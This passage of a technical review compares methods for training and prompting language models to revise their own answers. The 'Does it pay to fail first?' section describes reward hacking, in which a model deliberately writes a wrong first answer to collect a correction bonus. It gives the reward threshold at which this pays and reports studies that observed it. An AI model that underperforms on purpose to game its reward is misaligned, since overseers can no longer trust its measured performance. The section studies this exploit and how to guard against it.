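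Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't measure the spoiling rate, or how often a model changes right answers to wrong ones. A model that treated every answer as wrong could do well on it. He and colleagues found, using "Are you sure?" prompts, that a cue to reconsider can also lead a model to change right answers.

### Reflection inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models write long working before they submit an answer, and often go back over that working. In the best-known cases, this habit comes from RL with an answer key, or from distillation, which is SFT on transcripts of a model trained that way. Tsui found that reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones. For example, a distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama recovered from 91.6% of the arithmetic errors planted in its own reply, compared with 88.9% when the errors were in the user's message.

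In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what such models do with their own answers. They collected 3,427 transcripts from each of eight reasoning models, four trained by RL and four by distillation, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each candidate answer in the working, and people who checked a sample of its marks agreed with 94% of them. The researchers counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection.

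More than 90% of reflections either kept the same answer or replaced one right answer with another. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These figures understate how well the models correct errors, because most reflections on easy problems follow a right answer, which leaves nothing to correct. If a model starts with 70 right answers out of 100, keeps all of those right and gains 2.5 points, it has fixed 2.5 of its 30 wrong answers, or about 8%. That is still low, but it is four times the 2% that a count of all reflections might suggest. All eight models also improved, whereas the older models in Huang and colleagues' tests mostly got worse.

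The definition also excludes mistakes that a model catches before it first states an answer. This helps reconcile the two studies. A reasoning model may notice a planted mistake partway through its working, but any error left in its first answer is one that its own checking has already missed. Timing also seems to be part of the problem, because the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones and so did most of their rechecking where it was least useful.

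Kang and colleagues then tested whether imitating reflections teaches correction. They built six training sets by cutting transcripts off after the first through sixth candidate answers and having the original model finish each one. All the transcripts ended in a right answer, and each set had 28 million tokens. Two small models scored 4.05 points higher on average after supervised fine-tuning on the set with the most reflection than on the set with the least. Almost all of the gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better correction of mistakes.

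### A critic that accepts the first draft

In *ATLAS*, Qin, Cao and Xie (2026) ran several revision loops on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than any in the 2023 tests. The loops are more relevant here, but the paper used them as comparisons for its main method, in which the model requests independent attempts, reads them all, decides when it has enough and writes the final answer.

| Accuracy (%) | HLE-Verified (100 expert questions) | LiveCodeBench (175 programming problems) | GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions) | BabyVision (388 visual puzzles) |
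|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.0 | 77.1 | 83.3 | 19.6 |
| Self-Refine, critic can stop at once | 53.0 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 21.4 |
| Self-Refine, critic told to require three drafts | 58.0 | 82.3 | 85.4 | 21.1 |
| Eight rounds with "Wait", no critic | 51.0 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 21.9 |
| ATLAS, fresh attempts | 56.0 | 82.3 | 85.9 | 23.7 |

The ordinary Self-Refine loop ended when the model's critic approved a draft, which on most questions was the first. The model averaged between 1.05 and 1.68 drafts per question on the three benchmarks without images, so the scores in that row come mostly from answers it never revised and can't show whether it revises well. ChatGPT's "everything looks good" had also left answers unrevised three years earlier, but many of Sonnet's first drafts were right, and the critic had good reason to approve those.

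When Qin and colleagues told the critic not to accept anything before the third draft, accuracy rose ten points above a single attempt on the expert questions and about five points on programming. They also told it to set the draft's reasoning aside, form its own view and then look for the weakest step. Because they changed both things at once, it isn't clear whether the extra drafts or the more sceptical critic produced the gains. The ten-point gain is also uncertain because there were only 100 expert questions, and chance alone can easily move a score on that many by five points.

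The loop with "Wait" is closer to self-evolution because it has no critic or selector. In each of eight rounds, the model receives its previous reasoning with "Wait" added and continues, whether or not its first answer was right. The last answer was more accurate than a single attempt on all four benchmarks, though on the science questions the difference was one question.

Pooling the four benchmarks gives a steadier comparison. Out of 861 questions, the loop with "Wait" got 18 more right than a single attempt, the ordinary Self-Refine loop got 17 more, and the version that asked for three drafts got 29 more. Fresh, independent attempts did best, with 38 more. So Sonnet 4.6 could reread its work for eight rounds without the losses seen in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but the gain was only about two points. These results come from one mid-sized model and may not hold for stronger ones, just as the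 2023 results did not hold for Sonnet 4.6.

### Large gains with the model as its own judge

The best results for an untrained loop in this group come from Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*. On 203 hard programming problems, OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 63.5% to 73.9% over eight rounds and o3 from 57.1% to 71.9%, "without external feedback". Each round has three steps:

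1. The model writes two programs, each following a different strategy that it has planned in advance. The prompt contains the best program so far and a list of things to avoid.
2. It picks the best program found up to that point.
3. It compares the round's other programs with the best one, adds what went wrong to the list, and plans new strategies for the next round.

Step 2 is an in-loop selector and, after the last round, also the final selector. The model writes test cases, an interpreter runs the programs on them, and programs that pass more tests rank higher. The model also supplies the expected outputs, so the tests add no outside knowledge of the right answer. But the interpreter computes what each program actually does, which the model might get wrong. The method removes the answer key from the loop but still relies on selection, so it doesn't show self-evolution.

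Most of the gain came from the tests. With planned strategies but no test runs, o4-mini reached 66.5%, and the tests added another 7.4 points. For o3, they added 10.3 of the 14.8 points gained. The tests improved the choice among programs but hardly changed how often a correct one was found. o4-mini found a correct program at some point for 78.3% of the problems without tests and 78.8% with them. The share of problems where it found a correct program but didn't pick it fell from 11.8% to 4.9%.

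Zhuang and colleagues also tested the recursive self-aggregation method of Venkatraman and colleagues, which passes candidates on without ranking them, using the same number of programs per round. It reached 70.4% with o4-mini and 69.7% with o3, below the full method's scores but above the 66.5% and 61.6% that the models reached when they chose programs by judgement alone. The two loops differ in other ways, including how they use earlier programs, so selection may not account for the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that a loop without selection can keep much of the gain when the model is strong and sees more than one earlier attempt.

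The tests a model writes can also reflect its misunderstanding of a problem. One task was to turn one string of zeros and ones into another at the lowest total cost. For four rounds, the model's programs did well on its own tests but failed the real ones, because it had overlooked that temporarily flipping a digit that was already correct could lower the cost. This oversight eventually appeared in the list of failed approaches, and the model solved the problem in the fifth round. In the loop, o4-mini solved 36 problems like this one that it had failed in ten independent attempts. Repeated sampling therefore does not fully explain these successes, even though the loop used sixteen programs per problem.

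Of all 203 problems, by the last round the loop had solved 28% that the single attempt missed and lost 15% that the single attempt solved. Over eight rounds, it therefore fixed about 72% of the single attempt's failures and spoiled about a quarter of its successes. Some of the apparent spoiling may be due to luck in the single attempt, but a selector based on imperfect tests clearly doesn't eliminate spoiling.

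The method's mathematics results are weaker evidence about revision. Two open models made one attempt per round for 64 rounds, and a majority vote over the rounds reached 100% on the 30 problems of a 2025 American competition for each model. A vote over 64 independent attempts had already reached 96.7% and 93.3%, so the improvement was one problem for one model and two for the other. Adding earlier answers to a long prompt left accuracy at about 93%. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of old reasoning in the prompt, which their method avoids by using a short list of mistakes.

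## Supervised training and reinforcement learning compared on a second attempt

A model that can't improve its own answers might learn to with training. Kumar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained some copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash by SFT and others by RL, and compared how much the second answer to a mathematics problem improved on the first. Later studies use this experiment as their point of comparison. After the first answer, the researchers told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. They gave the same instruction whether the first answer was right or wrong. The second answer counted as final, so there was no selector.

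One problem is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The model trained with SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, got 24, and gave the right answer, 3.

### What the supervised models learned

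Both SFT methods used the model's own outputs, graded against an answer key. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) collected transcripts of two attempts, kept those in which a wrong answer became right, and trained the model on them. It repeated the process three times. Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem and trained the model to write the right one after the wrong one, so it didn't need successful revisions. Kumar and colleagues also tried both methods with extra examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when not to change an answer.

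| 500 MATH problems (%) | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
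| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

STaR made revision more harmful. All its training examples showed a wrong answer being replaced by a right one, so the model had no examples of keeping a right answer. Adding right-to-right examples, in which a correct answer stays correct, cut the share of problems where revision spoiled a right answer from 19.6% to 2.2%, but also halved the share where it fixed a wrong one. Pair-SFT did best among the SFT methods, with 27 problems fixed and 18 spoiled, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With right-to-right examples added, it neither fixed nor spoiled any.

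Kumar and colleagues identify two faults. The first is behaviour collapse, in which a model learns to give its best answer on the first attempt and then barely changes it on the second. To show this, they measured the edit distance between the two answers and divided it by their combined length. Edit distance is the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other. The untrained model sometimes rewrote much of its answer, while the SFT models made small edits or none.

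The second fault is distribution shift, a mismatch between the errors in the training data and the errors the model makes itself. During Pair-SFT training, Kumar and colleagues tested how well the model corrected two sets of first attempts, a fixed set from the original model and a set from the current model. The model got better at correcting the fixed set, even on problems outside the training data, but worse at correcting its own current answers. Training had changed which mistakes it made, so the examples no longer matched them.

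The clearest evidence of distribution shift comes from programming, where Pair-SFT taught a model to repair another model's programs but not to improve its own. Both methods trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Pair-SFT raised the model's success rate at repairing faulty programs written by an older model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the trained models revised their own programs on HumanEval, a different set of exercises, the success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3% with Pair-SFT and rose from 52.4% to 64.6% with SCoRe.

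### Why ordinary reinforcement learning also stops revising

RL deals with distribution shift because the model trains on answers it has just written, but it doesn't prevent behaviour collapse. Kumar and colleagues first tried the simplest version, which rewards only a correct second answer. Both attempts became more accurate during training, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

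Suppose there are 100 practice problems. One model gets 60 right on its first attempt and fixes the other 40 on its second. Another gets all 100 right on its first attempt, perhaps because it has memorised the solutions, and then copies each answer. Both get all 100 second answers right and earn the same reward. Memorised solutions don't help on new problems, and the second model hasn't learned to revise. Copying is probably also easier to learn, because anything that improves the first answer improves the copy.

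SCoRe makes copying less rewarding in two stages. Stage I rewards the second answer and penalises any change in the first:

maximise E[ r(y₂) − β₂ × KL(current first attempts, original first attempts) ].

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The weight β₂ was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. Since the first answers must stay about as good as before, the model can increase its reward only by writing better second answers.

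Stage II starts from that model and drops the strong penalty, keeping a weak one on both attempts. It rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second,

bonus = α × (r(y₂) − r(y₁)), with α = 10.

The four possible outcomes then earn very different rewards:

| Outcome | Reward for the first attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 11 |
| Right both times | 1 | 1 |
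| Wrong both times | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | −10 |

Copying a right answer still earns 1, but fixing a wrong one earns far more, and spoiling a right one costs almost as much.

### How much of the gain comes from revision

The paper's headline figure, a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH, is the difference between SCoRe's 4.4-point gain on the second attempt and the untrained model's 11.2-point loss. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

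Kumar and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time:

| MATH (%) | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| RL on single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of RL in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |

Removing either Stage I or the bonus cuts the gain between attempts by about half. The last row is the closest comparison between SFT and RL, because both versions start from the same Stage I model. STaR's gain is half as large as SCoRe's, and its second attempt is less accurate than SCoRe's first.

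The model in the second row, trained by RL to answer once, is a stronger baseline. It gets 61.8% right, and SCoRe's second attempt beats that by 2.6 points, or 13 problems out of 500, though SCoRe writes two answers to each problem. SCoRe leads Pair-SFT by 10.2 points on the second attempt, but it already led by 7.6 points on the first.

Revision looks better when the model can generate more answers per problem. With 32 answers per problem, a majority vote over independent answers gained 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting gained 10.5. Because the vote selects the final answer, this result doesn't show what a model can do alone, but it suggests that a revision can help more than another fresh attempt.

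### Does it pay to fail first?

If the rewards for both attempts are added together, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11, while two right answers earn 2. A model could therefore get more reward by deliberately making a mistake and then fixing it. SCoRe guards against this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so a right first attempt earns 1 whatever happens next, and the bonus counts only toward the second. In the MATH experiment, first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that the model had learned to fail first. There is no such comparison for code. On HumanEval, SCoRe's first attempt solved two fewer of the 164 problems than the untrained model's, which is too small a difference to suggest deliberate failure.

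The problem could arise if training assigned credit differently, passing a share γ of the second attempt's reward back to the first. The first attempt would then get a credit of 1 + γ if both answers were right, and γ(1 + α) if only the second was right. If the model can always fix its mistake, failing first gets more credit whenever γα is greater than 1, so at α = 10 any γ above 0.1 is enough. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which is below the threshold, and the model stopped revising.

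In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) did produce the failure. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights and gave each pair of attempts a single reward. When that reward was only the improvement between attempts, r₂ − r₁, the model often lowered the quality of its first program. Their method, CoCoS, uses r₂ − r₁/2 instead. Failing and then fixing the program still earns more than being right twice (1 against 0.5), but first-attempt accuracy held up at 45.0%.

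The likely reason is that the model fixed only about one wrong program in five, so a wrong first attempt was worth about 0.2 on average. It kept 96% of its correct programs, which made a correct first attempt worth about 0.46. If the model learned to plant mistakes that it could easily undo, a wrong first attempt would be worth more than a correct one. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, also saw the exploit in their own system, which rewards correcting a flawed first answer. They check first-answer accuracy to catch it.

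### Repeating the experiment on other models

SCoRe removes both selectors but keeps a training scorer, which needs an answer key or unit tests for every practice problem. Training covered only one revision per problem, on Gemini models that are now several generations old. When Kumar and colleagues let the MATH model continue for ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off. This is a poor match for the 75.7% expected after five revisions if the model kept fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones at constant rates. The researchers attribute the levelling off to answers soon drifting away from those the model saw in training.

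In *PAG* (2025), Jiang, Xiong and colleagues rebuilt SCoRe for two open models because the original code wasn't public. They averaged 32 samples per problem on the same 500 MATH problems, which makes small differences more reliable.

| First attempt, then second, with the change (%) | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Llama 3, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.2, 52.4 (−0.8) | 28.7, 26.6 (−2.1) |
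| RL on single attempts | 61.6, 62.4 (+0.8) | 32.4, 32.4 (0) |
| Plain RL on two attempts | 62.1, 64.0 (+1.9) | 33.3, 35.4 (+2.1) |
| SCoRe | 61.9, 63.9 (+2.0) | 32.0, 35.2 (+3.2) |
| PAG | 62.2, 65.2 (+3.0) | 35.1, 36.7 (+1.6) |

RL again taught the models to improve on a second attempt, by two or three points. SCoRe's design didn't increase this gain. It kept the small Qwen model changing its answers more often than plain RL did, but the extra changes didn't make the second answers more accurate. A low rate of changed answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model revises poorly, since it may be changing the right ones.

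Jiang and colleagues propose PAG, a method in which the model writes a verdict on its first answer and revises the answer only if it judges it wrong. Training uses an answer key to reward both correct answers and accurate verdicts, but the model doesn't have the key when it is used after training. Its final accuracy was 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points higher than that of plain RL in two comparisons.

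Cho and colleagues had more trouble with SCoRe. When they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, Stage I broke down and the reward fell to zero. They attribute this to how little the model revised its programs to begin with. Its incorrect second programs were almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the two programs are nearly the same, a penalty for changing the first also restrains the second. Removing the penalty prevented the breakdown, as did first using SFT to teach the model to write a different second program. Jiang and colleagues trained a Qwen model of the same size without a breakdown, but their model could already follow instructions, and its task was mathematics.

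Cho and colleagues also compared SFT and RL on MBPP. Plain SFT on one- and two-attempt examples gained 0.2 points between attempts, while the RL method CoCoS gained 9.2. ReVISE, an SFT method in which the model writes a special marker to decide whether to revise, gained 6.4 points, more than the 2.2 of a simpler RL method. But it started low, and its second-attempt accuracy of 41.2% was still below the first-attempt accuracy of the other trained models. SFT also transferred poorly to HumanEval, which none of the models had been trained on. A DeepSeek model trained with ReVISE fell from 23.8% to 19.0% on its second attempt, while the CoCoS version rose from 22.6% to 25.0%.

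In the newest test of SCoRe, Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with it and then showed each model an argument against its answer. This test is harder than Kumar and colleagues' instruction, which only raises the possibility of an error, because the arguments give reasons to believe there is one and are often wrong. SCoRe raised average first-answer accuracy from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. To compare only the decisions to keep or change an answer, Abbasloo and Cheng then gave every version the same first answers and the same arguments. When the first answer was right and the argument wrong, the SCoRe version of Qwen kept the right answer 49.6% of the time, against 53.4% for the untrained model. The SCoRe version of Gemma kept it 31.9% of the time, against 24.8% for the untrained model.

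Their alternative, Self-Disagreement, has the model answer, argue against its own answer in a separate prompt, judge the argument and answer again. The reward covers both answers and the judgment. Qwen and Gemma then both kept 89.4% of right answers against wrong arguments. But Qwen accepted only 58.3% of valid corrections instead of 84.0%, and Gemma accepted 63.0% instead of 93.2%.

Abbasloo and Cheng also ran three rounds in which each model wrote the objections to its own answers. This generation loop has no selector, but it tests steadiness more than improvement, because the model has to attack right answers as hard as wrong ones. Models trained with Self-Disagreement gave the most accurate answers in every round, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.1% after the first round to 72.0% after the third, and Gemma's fell from 57.1% to 52.4%. With SCoRe, Qwen's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 63.8%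 and Gemma's from 46.2% to 41.7%. None of the five training methods compared left either model more accurate after the third round than after the first.

### Can better examples rescue supervised training?

SFT on a transcript that goes from a wrong answer to a right one trains the model to write both. An easy fix, described in *S²R* (2025) and *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), is to keep the wrong answer in the transcript as context but leave it out of the training objective. The model is then trained to find and correct the error but not to make it. The 2026 recipe also ends the transcript as soon as a critique confirms a right answer, which teaches the model when to stop. S²R uses SFT only as preparation for RL.

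This doesn't solve distribution shift. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to solve it by closely imitating the models' mistakes. They trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. In a fifth of the worked solutions, they replaced one to four correct steps with errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They left the errors out of the training objective. For multiplication, 10,000 samples from their error generator reproduced more than 95% of the models' real errors exactly.

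The models still learned little about correcting real errors. Multiplication accuracy barely improved, and Sudoku accuracy rose by about ten points for two of the three models. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the real ones, which were made by a copy of the model trained on error-free solutions. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the real errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the same mistake.

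Wu and colleagues conclude that where an error occurs matters as much as its form. A model makes a wrong step where that step looks right to it, so the error is much harder for it to notice than the same error at a random point. This fits Tsui's finding that models caught few of their own uncorrected errors, even though SFT had sharply reduced the blind spot for planted errors. Wu and colleagues trained no RL model, so their experiment helps explain why SFT fails but does not show that RL would have done better on the same tasks. SFT also fell short in the EvoScale experiment on software patches.

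### Reward-weighted training on the model's own mistakes

RISE, the method introduced in *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), lies between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In each round, the current model makes several successive attempts at each problem. For every attempt, the researchers obtain a better response, either from a stronger model or by taking the best of 16 new samples from the same model. They then train the model to write the better response after its own earlier attempts. This resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that examples with higher rewards count for more and the mistakes in them are the model's own.

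After two rounds of training with a stronger model as teacher, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 37.3% on its first attempt at grade-school mathematics and 55.0% over five attempts. With ordinary SFT on the teacher's right answers, it went from 27.4% to 34.0%. The SFT examples included no earlier attempts, so that model lacked both practice at revising and the reward weights. In separate tests, the earlier attempts and the reward weights both helped, and the model's own mistakes made better training data than expert examples alone.

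The 17.7-point gain overstates the effect of revision because the five-attempt score comes from a majority vote over all five answers. A vote over five independent first attempts by the same model reached 51.0%, so revision added four points over voting alone.

Without the stronger model, revision did worse than independent attempts. Qu and colleagues trained Llama 3 with eight billion weights on its own best samples for one round. The trained model's accuracy was 65.6% on the first attempt and 73.8% with a vote over five successive attempts, but a vote over five independent answers reached 80.7%. Training raised first-attempt accuracy by about 20 points, but it increased the gain over five attempts by only one point, from 7.2 to 8.2. The researchers had the resources for only one round of this version and expected it to need more rounds or fully online RL.

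### What the model needs before reinforcement learning

SFT and RL can also work in sequence. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate mathematics problems into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A translation can be valid Lean and still state the wrong problem. Their model therefore writes a translation, criticises it and revises it in one continuous output until it finds no fault. The researchers first used SFT to teach the model this routine. They then used RL to reward correct final translations and accurate critiques along the way, with the Lean checker and two other language models scoring the outputs during training.

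| Correct translations (%) | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no revision | 82.7 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Revision after SFT only | 85.2 | 62.3 | 49.4 | 30.0 |
| Revision after SFT and RL | 87.7 | 65.6 | 57.3 | 46.7 |

These results are for the model with eight billion weights. SFT alone beat the one-pass version on all four sets, by 6.9 points on average, and RL added another 7.6. SFT did better here than in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because these transcripts contain explicit critiques. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so PutnamBench, with 644, gives more reliable evidence that RL helped. A language model judged these translations, but human experts who checked the fully trained model's work on the first two sets gave similar scores, 86.1% and 69.4%.

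During RL, the average output grew from 2,300 to 4,800 tokens, although the reward had no term for length. The model was checking its work more than it had learned to from SFT, whether by revising more times or by writing longer critiques. Removing the reward for critiques made no difference on the two easier sets but lowered the PutnamBench score from 57.3% to 52.1%.

RL can do much less to strengthen self-correction if the model rarely corrects itself to begin with. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this in Korean, where their models reasoned less well than in English. They trained three models by RL, rewarding correct answers and use of a set format. They then gave each model 100 problems from each of two mathematics collections, with a wrong solution to each problem, and counted how often it found and corrected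 the mistake.

| Successful corrections (%) | RL alone, grade-school problems | RL alone, MATH | Tuning then RL, grade-school problems | Tuning then RL, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 6 | 60 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 10 | 53 | 70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2 | 29 | 4 | 68 |

The tuning changed only the 100 or so neurons that mattered most for processing Korean. The training examples were solutions that began in English, moved to a mixture of English and Korean, and ended in Korean. Kim and colleagues conclude that RL works much better once a model can connect Korean problems to the reasoning it already does in English.

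But the examples also showed mistakes being corrected, so the tuned models had practised both correcting mistakes and reasoning in Korean. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, since either kind of practice would give RL more successful corrections to reinforce.

Qwen3 8B is the exception on grade-school problems, where it seldom corrected a mistake even after tuning. Kim and colleagues suggest that it can solve most of these problems directly, without revisiting the faulty solution. If so, a model may have a low correction count on easy problems because it ignores the earlier answer and starts again.

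## The EvoScale experiment: a trained loop with selection taken out

Most of the experiments that allowed a second attempt tested one revision of one answer. EvoScale, which Zeng and colleagues published in May 2025, runs for several rounds and puts several earlier answers into each prompt. The model writes patches for the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, which report bugs or missing features in public Python projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the model never sees.

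In Satori-SWE-32B, a retriever picks out the file that needs changing, and then an editing model reads the issue and the file and writes a patch without running any code. Both are trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights. EvoScale applies to the editing model, which can write a correct patch for many hard issues, but only in a small share of its attempts. EvoScale runs a loop that draws patches in batches until the patch budget is used up, rather than drawing 50 at once and searching them for a good one.

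EvoScale is based on evolutionary algorithms, which select good candidates and then mutate them at random. Random changes usually break a program, so in EvoScale the language model makes the changes. Each prompt includes only the latest batch of candidates, because the program's code already takes up much of the available space.

The in-loop selector is optional. If it is used, the model writes ten patches per round and a reward model keeps five for the next prompt. Otherwise, the model writes five and all of them, including any bad ones, go into the next prompt, as unranked candidates do in recursive self-aggregation. The model reads five earlier patches in both versions.

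### Three stages of training

Zeng and colleagues collected 29,404 issues for training, each with a reference patch, the fix that the project's own programmers wrote. The first stage, classical SFT, used 1,470 of them to train the model to write step-by-step reasoning followed by the reference patch. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the reasoning, but it often failed to solve the issues even after several tries. The researchers therefore showed it the reference patch and told it to write the reasoning as if it had never seen the answer.

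A model trained this way has no practice at reading earlier patches. The second stage, mutation SFT, supplies that practice. The classical SFT model wrote five patches for each of another 1,470 issues. DeepSeek-V3 reviewed the five one by one, again with the reference patch in view, and reasoned its way to the reference. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the base model on

maximise E[ log π(y* | x, C, 𝓔) ],

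where x is the issue, C the code, 𝓔 the five earlier patches, and y* the review, the reasoning and the reference patch together. The two stages used different issues because a model that has memorised the fixes writes patches that are too much alike, which leaves little for the next stage to improve.

The third stage, RL, started from the mutation SFT model and used 22,102 issues. Its objective is

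maximise E[ R(x, y) − R(x, y′) − λF(y) ].

R is a reward model's score for a patch, y is the new patch, y′ is one of the earlier patches in the prompt, F is a penalty for bad formatting, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The earlier patches came from the classical SFT model and from a saved version of an RL-trained model. The model in training doesn't write y′, so it can't raise its reward by making the earlier patch worse, as it could with a bonus like SCoRe's. Some training prompts contained no earlier patches, so training also covered first attempts.

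### What subtracting the old score does

The subtraction comes from potential-based reward shaping, a technique that Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. A loop of T rounds should end with a high score, but a reward given only at the end provides no feedback on the rounds before it. Shaping rewards each round by the change in score. If four successive patches score 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the three changes earn +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. They add up to 0.6, which is the last score minus the first, because the scores in between cancel:

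r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = R(x, y_T) − R(x, y₀).

With the first patch fixed, a model that maximises the sum also maximises the final score.

Zeng and colleagues trained on single rounds rather than on the sum, because generating whole loops takes too much computing. The cancellation therefore no longer applies. In the example, the patch that scored 0.4 gets a reward of −0.1 even if it contained the idea that made the score of 0.8 possible.

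The paper includes a proof that training on single rounds is enough for scores never to fall. The proof assumes a policy (a rule for choosing the next patch) that always picks, from all possible patches, the one that raises the score most. Writing the old patch again changes the score by zero, so the best option can't lower it. This policy wouldn't need a loop, because the patch that raises the score most is the best patch there is, whatever the old score was, and the policy would write it in the first revision. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover a trained model, which samples its patches and can easily write one that is worse than those it has read. Only experiments can show whether a real model improves from round to round.

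The formula has a second consequence. By the time the model writes y, the earlier patch and its score are fixed. RL updates the weights in the direction

E[ reward × ∇ log π(y) ],

where ∇ log π(y) is the change in weights that makes y more probable. Subtracting a fixed number b from every reward changes this by

−b × E[ ∇ log π(y) ] = −b × ∇(sum of all probabilities) = −b × ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible patches sum to one, so the model can't make every patch more probable at once, and subtracting the old patch's score from every new patch's reward doesn't change the average update. If the old patch scored 0.4, new patches that score 0.3 and 0.7 get rewards of −0.1 and +0.3 with the subtraction, and 0.3 and 0.7 without it. The difference between them is 0.4 either way. A number subtracted this way is called a baseline, and is usually used to make updates less noisy.

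EvoScale's objective therefore rewards the model for writing the best patch it can after reading the earlier ones, with no extra reward for improving on them. A model that ignored the earlier patches and wrote an equally good one from scratch would get the same reward. If the training teaches revision, it does so by putting earlier patches in the prompt.

The reward used in training also included a second copy of R(x, y), which Zeng and colleagues added because it made training more stable. By the same argument, doubling the score does little more than halve the relative weight of the formatting penalty, on average. Their formula also subtracts the sum of the five earlier scores, although they describe it as the average. If the five patches scored 0.4 each and the new one scores 0.9, the reward before the penalty is −0.2 with the sum and 1.4 with the average. The expected update is the same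 either way, but a baseline so far from the typical reward can add a lot of noise.

All this applies to raw rewards, but RL algorithms usually rescale them. GRPO subtracts the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt, so the old score cancels exactly. Zeng and colleagues used REINFORCE++, which rescales rewards across a batch of different prompts, so subtracting the old score can matter. Suppose an easy issue goes from 0.8 to 0.7 and a hard one from 0.2 to 0.4. Measured against the batch average of 0.55, the easy issue's new patch gets +0.15 even though its score fell, while the hard issue's gets −0.15 even though its score rose. Subtracting the old scores first would reverse the signs. Over enough attempts these differences average out, except for their effect on the overall size of the updates, but a training run has only eight attempts per prompt.

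*Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same baseline argument about a related method, in which a model rewrites the instructions given to another copy of itself. In the paper's tests, the system answered 67.3% of database questions correctly with the old score as the baseline and 63.0% with GRPO's version. GRPO estimated its average from only four attempts and also divides by the standard deviation, so its updates may have been noisier or weighted differently. The choice of baseline can therefore affect how well training works, even when it leaves the training goal unchanged.

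### The loop with and without the selector

For their main comparisons, Zeng and colleagues told the editing model which file to change and averaged three runs. The classical SFT model didn't improve over the rounds, even when the reward model chose the best five of ten patches for each new prompt. More training data didn't help. The mutation SFT model improved with this selection, and in later rounds it overtook the best of 40 independent patches from the classical model, but it stopped improving without the selection. The RL model kept improving for up to four rounds with five unselected patches in each new prompt.

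So mutation SFT taught the model to use good earlier patches, and RL taught it to cope with bad ones as well. The average reward score supports this. It rose in every round for the RL model, and a final selector can't have inflated it because the average covers all the patches in a round.

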